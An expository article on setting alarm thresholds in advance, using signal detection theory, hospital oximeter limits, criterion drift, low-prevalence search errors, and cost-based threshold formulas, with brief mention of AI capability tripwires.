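# Alarm thresholds fixed in advance as a defense against drifting standards of alarm

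## What an alarm threshold is and what it means to fix one in advance

An alarm threshold is the amount of evidence at which an observer or a rule raises the alarm. Every smoke detector and every radiologist has one, though the radiologist may never have put hers into words. As quiet days pass, people who watch for danger tend to change how much evidence they require, usually to more. One defense is precommitment, which means fixing a later decision in advance and making it difficult or impossible to reverse. The watchers choose the threshold before the watch begins, using a model of the danger and of the harm each kind of mistake would do, and then make the threshold hard to change. Hospitals do something like this with the alarms on bedside monitors, and AI developers do it with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer says in advance that it will need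 stronger safeguards.

A hospital bedside monitor is a simple example. A pulse oximeter, a small sensor usually clipped to a fingertip, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood as a percentage of what the blood could carry. The monitor sounds an alarm when the reading stays below a set limit for some seconds. The most commonly recommended limit is 90 percent, according to *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016). A unit that adopts this limit soon finds that many alarms come from patients who moved a hand or whose oxygen always runs a little low, and someone suggests lowering it to 88. The unit can keep the limit and put up with the noise, or it can let staff change it. The intensive care unit studied in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues,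 2018) had lowered its limit from 90 to 88 percent in February 2016. In one group of surgical patients that Lansdowne and colleagues cite, the same change removed 45 percent of all alarms.

Thresholds other than 90 are also defensible. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, a review of breathing failure after surgery, reports that 37 percent of the patients in one study fell to 90 or below, many of them in no immediate danger, and that one large hospital sets the alarm for its surgical patients at 80. Whether a unit was wise to lower its threshold from 90 to 88 depends on what the lost alarms were, which a count of alarms can't show.

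### Evidence, threshold and the four outcomes

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1940s, provides the vocabulary for this choice. It assumes that everything the watcher sees can be reduced to one quantity, the strength of the evidence for danger. On an oximeter the evidence grows stronger as the reading falls, so *lowering* the oxygen limit *raises* the alarm threshold. Evidence is usually stronger when there is danger than when there isn't, but it varies in both cases. An oximeter may read 91 for a while on a patient in trouble and 86 on a comfortable patient with a loose sensor. A graph of how often each strength of evidence occurs therefore has two overlapping humps, one for harmless cases and one for dangerous cases. Because they overlap, no threshold can separate the two kinds of case without error.

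Because they overlap, a yes-or-no rule has four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if danger is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Silence is a miss if danger is present and a correct rejection if it is absent.

How often each outcome occurs depends on two separate things, sensitivity and the placement of the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two humps, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the evidence separates danger from no danger, wherever the threshold is. The literature also calls the threshold's placement the criterion. Both can be calculated from an observer's record. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the usual formula for sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard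 bell curve.

In the table, sensitivity is constant at d′ = 2 and only the threshold varies, measured in standard deviations above the center of the distribution for harmless cases.

| Threshold | Misses per 100 dangerous cases | False alarms per 100 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 31 |
| 1.0 (midway) | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 7 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 2 |

Each step down the table gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and moving the threshold can't reduce both. That takes better evidence. With d′ = 3, a threshold midway between the humps gives 7 false alarms and 7 misses. The unit that lowers its threshold from 90 to 88 takes a step down the table, so its monitors are quieter but no better at distinguishing sick patients from well ones.

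### Drift, updating and why they look alike

*Criterion drift* is a change in the threshold that repeated experience causes but does not justify, given what the experience shows about the danger. *Rational updating* is a change in the threshold that follows from new evidence about the probability of danger, the harm from errors or the quality of the signal. These definitions are based on *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015), which explains how a formula combines those three quantities to give the best threshold.

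Their example is a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. If it rains on half of all days and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should drive whenever the chance of rain looks like 50 percent or more. If she moves to a drier town, she should require a darker sky before driving. A good raincoat would have the same effect, since it makes a wet ride less unpleasant. But if the climate, her coat and her eyesight haven't changed, and she requires a darker sky in June than she did in January because she cycled under gray clouds all spring and stayed dry, her standard seems to have drifted.

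But staying dry is also evidence of lower risk. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, a forum post, gives the example of twenty high-risk years that all passed without a catastrophe. If each year had a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, such a run would happen about once in a million tries. If the chance were 5 percent, it would happen 36 percent of the time. The run is about 375,000 times more likely at the lower probability, so ignoring it would be obstinate.

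But twenty quiet years provide little evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. Their probability is 82 percent if the risk is 1 percent a year and 98 percent if it is 0.1 percent, so the record favors the safer hypothesis by a factor of only 1.2. Two watchers can therefore see the same twenty quiet years and relax by the same amount, with one updating on the evidence and the other drifting. Which one is drifting depends on which risks were plausible to begin with, and nobody can determine that by counting alarms.

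Psychologists who study near-misses have faced this ambiguity. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who learned of near-misses then chose riskier options because the danger felt smaller. They distinguish this felt risk from calculated statistical risk, and they had to consider Bayesian updating, the textbook form of learning from evidence, as a rival explanation.

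Suppose two hospital nurses each lower a patient's oxygen alarm limit to 88%. One does it because the patient has chronic lung disease, for which treatment changes at 88%, according to *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*. The other does it because they are tired of the noise. The monitor would log both changes identically. Staff at the hospital in that survey had no standard procedure for adjusting limits, so they had no written rule against which to check such changes.

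A decline in alarms need not mean that the threshold has moved. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling hit rate can come from a stricter threshold or from lost sensitivity. The midway row of the table shows 84 hits and 16 false alarms per hundred. If the threshold rises to 1.5, hits fall to 69 and false alarms to 7. If instead sensitivity drops from 2 to 1 and the threshold stays midway, hits again fall to 69, but false alarms rise to 31. Only the false alarms distinguish the two causes. If they were close to zero from the start, as in many experiments on long watches, they cannot fall further, and the two causes can't be told apart. A third possibility is that the watcher has stopped looking. Researchers have argued over these explanations since 1963. In that year, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, one pair of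 experimenters attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, and another pair attributed it to lost sensitivity.

People can also adjust their alarm thresholds too little. Meyer and Kuchar describe a large body of experiments in which this happened when the probability of a signal or the payoffs changed, a habit known as "sluggish beta". A threshold that people carry in their heads may therefore drift without good reason and still not move enough when conditions change. Writing it down in advance doesn't by itself correct either fault, but it makes every later change something that a particular person did on a particular date, so others can ask why.

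### The four parts of a precommitted alarm

A complete commitment to an alarm threshold has four parts: a threshold value, a measurement that someone compares with it, a response that follows, and a barrier to changing any of these. A threshold whose crossing triggers a response named in advance is called a tripwire. For the oximeter, "the limit is 90" gives only the value, 90 percent. The measurement includes the sensor and the number of seconds the reading must stay low. The response is that a nurse comes to the bedside. The barrier is whatever stops people from changing the settings, such as a password, a policy, or a doctor's signature.

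Fixing only one part of an alarm threshold leaves the others free to change. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87 percent of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A unit could eliminate most of these short alarms, without changing a limit, by making its monitors wait an extra half minute before sounding. That may be good practice, since brief dips often correct themselves, but it changes how much evidence the alarm requires, and a rule that fixes only the number 90 would allow it. Staff can also stop the measurement altogether. One of the 27 nurses whom Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* had seen others switch off blood-pressure monitoring, after which the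 machine stays silent however low the pressure falls.

The response is harder to fix, because a person who hears an alarm is a second detector with her own threshold. Meyer and Kuchar calculate what an ideal person would do with an alarm exactly as sensitive as she is (d′ = 1 for both) when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where zero lies midway between the humps and lower numbers mean a greater readiness to act, her best threshold is −0.69 without an alarm system. With one, it is −1.32 when the alarm sounds and +0.31 when it is silent. Fixing the alarm's threshold therefore doesn't fix the threshold of the person responding to it, even if her judgment is perfect.

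In practice, people's willingness to answer an alarm can change a good deal while its set threshold stays the same. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, a study from Nairobi, repeats a rule of thumb that people answer alarms about as often as they believe them: 90 percent of the time if the system seems 90 percent reliable, and 10 percent if it seems 10 percent reliable. Some discounting of an unreliable alarm is reasonable, but matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability is not. If one alarm in ten is real and the nurse knows nothing else, she should answer all of them whenever a missed emergency is worse than nine unnecessary trips to the bedside, as it surely is in intensive care. An inspector who checked only the limit set on the monitor would find nothing wrong, even if nurses were ignoring most of the alarms.

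Hospitals usually have layers of control over alarm limits. Administrators and engineers can set the defaults for a whole unit, and nurses adjust the limits for individual patients. The software that Ruppel and colleagues tested deliberately makes the nurses' adjustments easier. When a nurse silences the same alarm for the fifth time in half an hour, a window opens in which she can change the limit. The prompt is well timed for a patient whose oxygen is always low, but it also comes when a tired nurse is most likely to change the limit for a bad reason. Restrictions strict enough to stop her would also stop a colleague with good reason to change the limit for a lung patient, and no level of restriction avoids that conflict entirely.

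### Dangers that give no feedback

Intensive care units at least get feedback on their alarm limits. Patients deteriorate every week, so a unit that has set its limit far too low will find out. Most models of how people learn a threshold rely on similar feedback. They adjust the threshold from trial to trial according to the feedback on each decision, as Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*.

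Rare catastrophes break that loop. Suppose danger is present in one case out of a thousand and the watcher works at the midway row of the table. She will get nearly 190 false alarms for every true one. If the danger has not yet occurred, her record contains only false alarms and correct rejections, and nobody can work out from those alone how sensitive she is or whether her threshold is too high. She can see that a higher threshold reduces false alarms. It also makes misses more likely, but she won't see any evidence of that until the first miss.

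The rule of three, used in drug safety, shows how little a clean record proves. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger broke up in January 1986. NASA had come to see the trouble with the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. By the rule of three, 24 safe returns are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as one in eight per flight. Even that estimate assumes the flights were alike, and engineers had warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch.

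Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 uneventful cases. For a danger that comes up once a year, collecting them would take 3,000 years, and a danger that would be the first of its kind may have no comparable cases to count. Whoever sets the threshold for such a danger has to base it on a threat model, which is an explicit account of how the harm could happen, who or what would cause it, and what it would require.

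## How repeated uneventful experience moves a threshold

People who watch for danger keep learning even when nothing happens. Models of this learning differ in which outcomes move the threshold, so depending on the model, a long quiet period may raise it without limit, raise it slightly, or lower it.

### Learning from errors

In *A note on learning signal detection* (1962), the mathematician Mark Kac proposed one of the simplest rules, in which the threshold moves only after an error. A false alarm raises it by a fixed step, so the next alarm needs more evidence, and a miss lowers it by the same step. Kac showed that this rule can bring a detector to the point where false alarms and misses are equally probable. According to *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task*, the rule works because a run of false alarms raises the threshold, the higher threshold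 produces more misses, and the misses lower it again. The threshold keeps fluctuating around the balance point, and smaller steps keep it closer.

In 1971 Dorfman and Biderman generalized the rule by giving each of the four outcomes its own step. If *c* is the current threshold, the version that Koß and colleagues set out looks like this:

| Outcome | Next threshold |
|---|---|
| False alarm | *c* + step 1 |
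| Miss | *c* − step 2 |
| Correct rejection | *c* + step 3 |
| Hit | *c* − step 4 |

Kac's rule sets steps 3 and 4 to zero, so the watcher learns only from errors and her threshold settles. If steps 1 and 2 are zero instead, she learns only from successes and her threshold does not settle. Every correct silence raises it, which makes silence more likely next time. Eventually she gives the same answer to everything, and if danger is rare, that answer will be "no alarm".

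Koß and colleagues describe a fix in which the threshold leaks part of the way back to a neutral point after every trial. The leak keeps the threshold from drifting without limit, but it can still settle in a bad place. Suppose the neutral point lies midway between the two humps, each correct silence raises the threshold by 0.2 standard deviations, and a tenth of its distance from neutral leaks away on each trial. After a long quiet run, the threshold would sit about two standard deviations above neutral, and at d′ = 2 the watcher would miss 84 percent of dangers.

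None of these rules describes people exactly. According to the review that opens *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies* (Treisman and Williams, 1984), Dorfman and two colleagues had to add random wandering of the threshold to make their model fit, and Kubovy and Healy found evidence in 1977 against the whole family of rules. The rules still help show what happens when one kind of feedback disappears.

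### A threshold that only climbs

Suppose a watcher makes one decision per period, such as a shift or a day. Her sensitivity is d′ = 2, and danger is present in 1 percent of periods. As in the earlier table, the threshold is in standard deviations above the center of the harmless hump. She starts at −0.156, the best value under these conditions if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. At this threshold, she raises a false alarm in 56 of every 100 harmless periods and misses fewer than 2 of every 100 dangers.

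She now follows Kac's rule with a step of 0.2. The step size is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for a watcher like this one. If she learns of every error, the threshold settles where the expected upward and downward movements cancel:

0.99 × false-alarm rate = 0.01 × miss rate

The solution, a threshold of about 2.46, is a bad one because she now misses 68 percent of dangers. She raises the alarm in 1 percent of periods, exactly as often as danger occurs, but two alarms in three are false. Psychologists call matching the two frequencies in this way probability matching, and Koß and colleagues note that people do it in some experiments with feedback. Full feedback has not protected her because the rule ignores how bad each error is. If a miss moved the threshold a thousand times as far as a false alarm did, the balance point would be about 0.25, much closer to where she started.

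If nobody looks when she stays silent, she never learns of her misses. She still learns of her false alarms, because someone goes to look and finds nothing. The threshold therefore never steps down, and its average rise per period is 0.2 × 0.99 × the false-alarm rate. Adding up that rise over successive periods gives the following path.

| Periods elapsed | Threshold | Misses per 100 dangerous cases | False alarms per 100 harmless cases |
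|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.156 | 2 | 56 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 31 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 16 | 16 |
| 44 | 1.5 | 31 | 7 |
| 111 | 2.0 | 50 | 2 |
| 335 | 2.5 | 69 | 0.6 |
| 1,280 | 3.0 | 84 | 0.1 |

The climb slows as false alarms become rarer, but it never stops, because some harmless period will always look bad enough to set off another. Nine false alarms carry her threshold past 1.5. Halving the step would double all the times without changing the direction of the drift. With a step of 0.01, she would need about 880 periods to reach 1.5, or nearly two and a half years of daily decisions.

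This is criterion drift, not rational updating, because she has learned nothing new. The danger is as common as before, and a watcher who starts at −0.156 should expect a false alarm more often than not. Better reporting of misses would not have helped much early on either, because there is a 64 percent chance that 44 periods pass with no danger, and so no misses to report.

### A threshold with a short memory

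The psychologists Treisman and Williams objected to a version of these rules that runs without feedback. If each "no" raises the threshold and so makes another "no" more likely, the threshold could drift out of range and stay there, but they saw no sign that this happens in practice. In their alternative, a slow process sets a reference threshold from past experience, instructions and the stakes, and fast processes make small temporary adjustments around it.

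Each answer leaves a trace. In a typical detection task a "no" leaves a trace that raises the threshold, and a "yes" leaves one that lowers it. Every trace shrinks by a constant amount per trial until it disappears. The threshold at any moment is the reference value plus whatever traces remain:

threshold = reference + sum of surviving traces

Treisman and Williams played listeners a faint tone in white noise on every trial, without telling them that it was always there. In the average data of the six listeners whose answers depended on earlier ones, each answer shifted the threshold by an amount that started at 0.27 standard deviations and shrank by 0.08 per trial, so only the last three answers mattered. By those figures, an unbroken run of "no" answers raises the threshold by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the threshold stops rising after three answers.

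They expect such a mechanism because similar events tend to follow one another. A predator that has just seen prey is likely to see more, and one that has seen none for a while should expect less. A second fast process pushes the threshold in the opposite direction and keeps the answers informative, since an observer who always says "no" conveys no information.

If this theory is right, the short-term effects of quiet experience are small and fade within seconds, so drift over months would have to come from changes in the reference threshold. Treisman and Williams allow that accumulated experience can change the reference, but their equations for the traces don't describe how. The runaway in the worked example is therefore still a prediction about how one-sided feedback would affect a watcher who keeps adding up her corrections. Experiments would have to test whether people do that.

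### Rare targets, rare losses and false alarms

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later had people search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives, and misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50 to 2 percent. The main cause was a stricter threshold, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) recount in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare.

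People can also grow careless about one kind of danger while staying alert to others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players caught those 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. A single threshold for "something illegal" can't easily explain that gap. The players may have known the rare items less well, but the psychologist Stephen Mitroff thinks they adjusted their search to the frequency of each item.

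Missing more targets when they are rare can be reasonable, as the commuter's stricter standard was after she moved to a drier town. With d′ = 2 and misses and false alarms equally bad, a fall in prevalence from 50 to 10 percent justifies raising the threshold by 1.1 standard deviations, after which even an ideal observer misses 54 percent of targets instead of 16 percent. The result is worrying because the errors in real screening are not equally bad. A missed gun is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, and a screener whose threshold depends only on how often guns appear gives that difference too little weight.

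Some of the misses may have nothing to do with the threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often the attention of 60 people strayed while they searched for targets that were present 10 or 50 percent of the time. The title gives their conclusion. Another hint comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that people who received feedback sometimes rejected even the clearest examples when targets became rare, which a modest shift in threshold wouldn't explain. They also answered faster, so part of the problem may be that people stop looking too soon.

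In decisions with money at stake, people who learn about a risk from experience act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Barron and Erev reported this in 2003 and Hertwig and colleagues in 2004. Prospect theory, the standard account of choices between described gambles, would predict the opposite. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested 110 people, each of whom faced one of four tasks for 100 rounds. In the task closest to a watch for danger, one button always gave zero points. The other gave 1 point nine times in ten and took away 10 points one time in ten, for an average loss of 0.1 per press. Nobody told the players these odds, but after every round they saw what both buttons would have given. They chose the losing button 71 percent of the time.

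These players had complete feedback, including about the losses they had avoided, so missing information can't be the whole explanation for complacency. A common explanation is that people rely on a small sample of past rounds. Someone who consults only five rounds will see no loss 59 percent of the time, and the risky button will then seem to offer a gain with no risk. If the loss came up once in a hundred rounds, the figure would be 95 percent.

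Losses deterred the players less than one might expect. Immediately after a 10-point loss, 67 percent of those who had just pressed the risky button pressed it again, compared with 78 percent after a gain. Players were least cautious three rounds after a loss, then slowly became more cautious again. Horowitz and Plonsky also gave the tasks to two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models chose the losing button even more often than people did, between 74 and 90 percent of the time. They avoided it right after a loss, but this effect had almost disappeared by the second round.

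False alarms also raise the threshold of the people who hear them, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the second threat. This resembles the upward step in Kac's rule, though what changed was a fear response rather than a decision.

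Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different recent records of false tornado warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Wickens and colleagues (2009) found no such effect for collision alerts in American air traffic control. Nearly half the alerts were false, but controllers at the centers with the most false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond. Neither study tested why, but the results may differ because a controller can check an alert against the radar screen in seconds, while a family deciding whether to run to the basement has no such quick test.

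### When rarity produces more alarms

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that students' threshold for calling a dot blue fell as blue dots became rare. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which suggests that watchers grow less alert as danger becomes rare. The researchers showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, the share fell in stages after the 200th dot and reached 6 percent by the 351st. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

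The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the change came all at once. It also appeared when they told students to answer the same way whenever they saw the same dot again, and when they added a $10 prize for each of the five most consistent students. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

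The same thing happened with judgments closer to a safety officer's work. In one study, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. In another study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

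Treisman and Williams had seen something similar in 1984. They told four listeners to expect a tone on about half the trials, but each block opened with a few fading tones and then played only noise. Each listener gave 1,200 answers to this noise, and none realized the tone was gone. Three kept saying "yes" on close to half of the trials, and the fourth somewhat less often. During these uneventful trials, they lowered their thresholds until noise alone produced about as many detections as they expected to make.

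Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the disagreement, because Wolfe's searchers had been told after each trial whether they were right and Levari's students had not. They gave the dot task to 60 people online and analyzed data from 51. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback and once without. Each time, 50 percent of the dots were blue for 200 trials and 10 percent for the next 400. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case, which suggests that the threshold had moved in opposite directions.

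Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when two groups of about a hundred people searched for a letter T among Ls. The group that received feedback missed more targets when 20 percent of displays contained one than when 80 percent did. In the group without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but people made more false alarms when targets were rare.

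Lyu and colleagues think the direction in which the threshold moves depends on what people can monitor. When targets are rare, someone who sees her errors will notice mostly false alarms. At the midway threshold with d′ = 2, a prevalence of 10 percent gives nine false alarms for every miss, so most of her corrections raise the threshold, as they do in Kac's rule. Someone who can't see her errors can still notice that she is saying "yes" less often. She may then conclude that she has become too strict, and lower her threshold.

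This account doesn't easily explain why Levari's warning didn't help. If people loosen their standards because they don't realize that targets have become rarer, telling them so should help. Lyu and colleagues answer that people often fail to use base rates even when they know them. Levari and colleagues had instead proposed that people judge each item against the others they have seen recently, so a purplish dot looks bluer in a run of purple ones. That explanation fits the failed warning better, but it doesn't explain why feedback should reverse the effect. Both processes may operate at once.

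Recent training also affects the threshold. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people and a range of shapes from bumpy to rounded. People who began without feedback widened the category as its members became rare. Those who began with feedback did not widen it after the feedback stopped, and they seem to have kept the strict threshold. Growns and Kukucka also found an exception among fingerprint examiners, who became stricter at low prevalence with feedback and did not shift without it.

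Someone watching for rare catastrophes fits neither condition, because she usually learns of her false alarms but not of her misses. Under the error-correction rules, such one-sided feedback should raise the threshold. The feedback results suggest the same, but Lyu and colleagues say that incomplete and delayed feedback still need to be tested. Where nobody can check an alarm at all, the concept-change result is probably the better guide. An ethics board that rejects a proposal never learns whether the study would have hurt anyone, and its members may find more and more to object to as the proposals improve.

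### Telling drift from ordinary variation

A threshold can also drift at random, and this drift can look like learning. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated a decision-maker that chose left or right thousands of times while its threshold drifted slowly at random. The decision-maker learned nothing from the outcomes, but a standard analysis made it appear to repeat its earlier choices, especially after errors. This happened because a threshold that is off to one side for a while produces the same choice, and the same mistake, repeatedly.

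Other researchers had proposed subtracting any apparent backward influence between trials from the apparent forward influence. A trial can't influence the one before it, so apparent backward influence must come from slow wandering. Gupta and Brody confirmed that this correction works if the decision-maker isn't learning. If it is learning, the correction can produce a false pattern. For example, a simulated agent that repeated rewarded choices and ignored its errors also appeared to switch after errors. Gupta and Brody recommend fitting a single model that includes both learning and random wandering, which recovered the true pattern from simulated data.

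A moving threshold also distorts the measurement of sensitivity. According to *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, the usual formula for d′ assumes that the threshold stays constant within each condition. Trial-to-trial movement may do little harm. Treisman and Williams estimated that it made up 7 to 10 percent of the total variance in their detection tasks, which would lower the measured d′ by about 5 percent. A large drift lowers it much more. Suppose a watcher with a true d′ of 2 spends half her watch with a threshold of 0 and the other half with a threshold of 2. Over the whole watch, she has 74 percent hits and 26 percent false alarms, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. An analyst using this formula would conclude that she had become less able to recognize danger, when she had only changed how much evidence she required.

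Comparing the early and late halves of the record would reveal a shift in the threshold only if each half contained enough dangers to estimate a hit rate. Levari and colleagues could measure the shift because they showed participants the same shades at the beginning and the end. People watching for rare dangers seldom see the same case twice unless someone plants test cases among the real ones.

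## Deriving a threshold from a threat model and the costs of error

A watcher who rarely learns of her misses can't find a good threshold from experience, but she can calculate one before the watch begins. She needs to know the probability of the danger, how bad each kind of error would be, and how sensitive her evidence is. The watcher whose threshold rose from −0.156 under Kac's rule calculated that starting value this way.

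### The formula

Suppose she has some evidence in front of her and correct answers cost nothing. Silence is the worse bet when

probability of danger × cost of a miss > probability of no danger × cost of a false alarm

Both probabilities here take the evidence into account. Bayes' rule separates what she believed beforehand from what the evidence adds. Let *p* be the probability of danger before she looks. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common this evidence is in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. She should raise the alarm when

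likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Meyer and Kuchar give a longer version of the formula in which correct answers can have costs too. This matters when the response to an alarm only partly works, because the relevant cost is then the cost of a missed danger minus the cost of a caught one. If the response prevents half the damage, the cost to enter is half the cost of a miss.

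When both humps are bell curves of the same width, the rule reduces to one point on the scale of evidence. At strength *x*, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′*x* − d′²/2. Write "ratio" for the whole right-hand side of the rule, and the threshold is

threshold = d′/2 + ln(ratio) / d′

counting from the center of the harmless hump. The first term is the midpoint between the humps. The second pulls the threshold below the midpoint when the ratio is less than 1, and pushes it above when the ratio is more than 1.

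The base case is the watcher from the Kac example, with *p* = 0.01, d′ = 2, and a miss counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099, and its logarithm is about −2.31. Dividing that by d′ and adding the midpoint of 1 gives her starting threshold of −0.156. At that threshold, her false alarm rate is 56 percent and her miss rate is 1.6 percent.

### Why the best alarm can be usually false

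The alarm is set correctly even though it sounds on more than half of all harmless days, because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In the base case, there are about 57 false alarms for every true one. At the threshold, the chance of danger is 1 in 1,001, which is the point where sounding the alarm and staying silent have the same expected harm.

Never raising the alarm gives an average loss of 10 per period, if one false alarm counts as a loss of 1. The threshold midway between the humps, which makes the two error rates equal and may look like the neutral choice, gives an average loss of 1.74. Always raising the alarm gives 0.99, and the best threshold gives 0.71.

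Using the evidence lowers this watcher's average cost by only about 28 percent compared with sounding the alarm every day without looking at it. If she can't tolerate so many false alarms, better evidence would help her more than a stricter threshold. With d′ = 3, the best threshold gives false alarms in 23 percent of harmless periods and misses 1.2 percent of dangers, and the average cost falls to 0.35.

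The calculation assumes that somebody answers every alarm. Suppose false alarms wear people down until they answer only half. The watcher's low threshold then leads to a loss of about 5.4 per period, because half the dangers she catches go unanswered. A midway threshold would lead to a third of that loss if people answered every alarm. The formula doesn't account for whether responders will tolerate the threshold it produces, so anyone who uses it has to consider that separately.

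The response also determines how much of a burden a false alarm is. Sending a nurse to a bedside is a small burden, while delaying a product by six months is a large one. If the response becomes ten times as burdensome and nothing else changes, the best threshold in the base case rises from −0.156 to about 1. A committee that agrees on a threshold before picking the response has left out one of the inputs. Karnofsky (2024) makes a similar point about AI in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, arguing that the less burdensome a precaution is, the less proof of danger it needs.

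### When the inputs are rough guesses

For a danger that has never occurred, guesses at *p* and at the costs may each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At d′ = 2, each factor of ten moves the threshold by ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 standard deviations.

| Probability of danger | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False alarms per 100 harmless periods | Misses per 100 dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
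| 0.1 | 10,000 | −2.51 | 99 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | −1.36 | 91 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | −1.31 | 90 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | −0.16 | 56 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 2.15 | 1.6 | 56 |

The best policy alarms almost every day in the top row and misses more than half of all dangers in the bottom row, though the evidence is equally good in both. For small *p*, the best threshold depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and the relative cost of a miss. Two people can therefore disagree about both numbers and still want the same threshold, as in the two rows with 16 false alarms.

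The guesses matter more when sensitivity (d′) is low. A tenfold change in a guess moves the threshold by about 0.8 standard deviations when d′ is 3 and by 2.3 when d′ is 1, so when the evidence is weak, the decision depends mostly on the guesses.

If a watcher thinks 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 are equally likely values of *p*, the right number to use is their average, 0.037, rather than the middle value, because the expected cost of any given threshold is linear in *p*. The best threshold is then −0.82, with false alarms in about 80 percent of harmless periods. Being unsure by a factor of ten in each direction makes her more cautious than if she were sure of 0.01. This also suits the costs, since setting *p* too low usually does more damage than setting it too high.

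The average has a weakness, though, because the highest of her three guesses contributes nine-tenths of it. Anyone can lower the threshold by adding a frightening scenario with a modest probability, or raise it by arguing that such a scenario should be excluded. Most of the dispute will be about the most extreme guess, which probably has the least evidence behind it.

### Thresholds that need no probability

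Some statistical rules set a threshold without an estimate of *p*. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that when one kind of error is capped, a threshold on the likelihood ratio minimizes the other. Researchers usually cap false alarms. Someone watching for catastrophes would instead cap misses and accept the fewest false alarms compatible with that cap. At d′ = 2, capping misses at 1 percent puts the threshold at −0.33.

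Another rule, called minimax, picks the threshold whose worst possible average cost is lowest. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The worst case is either that danger is never present, so her only errors are false alarms, or that it is always present, so her only errors are misses. The best threshold, −1.13, makes the average cost the same in both cases, and that cost is then 0.87 per period whatever *p* is.

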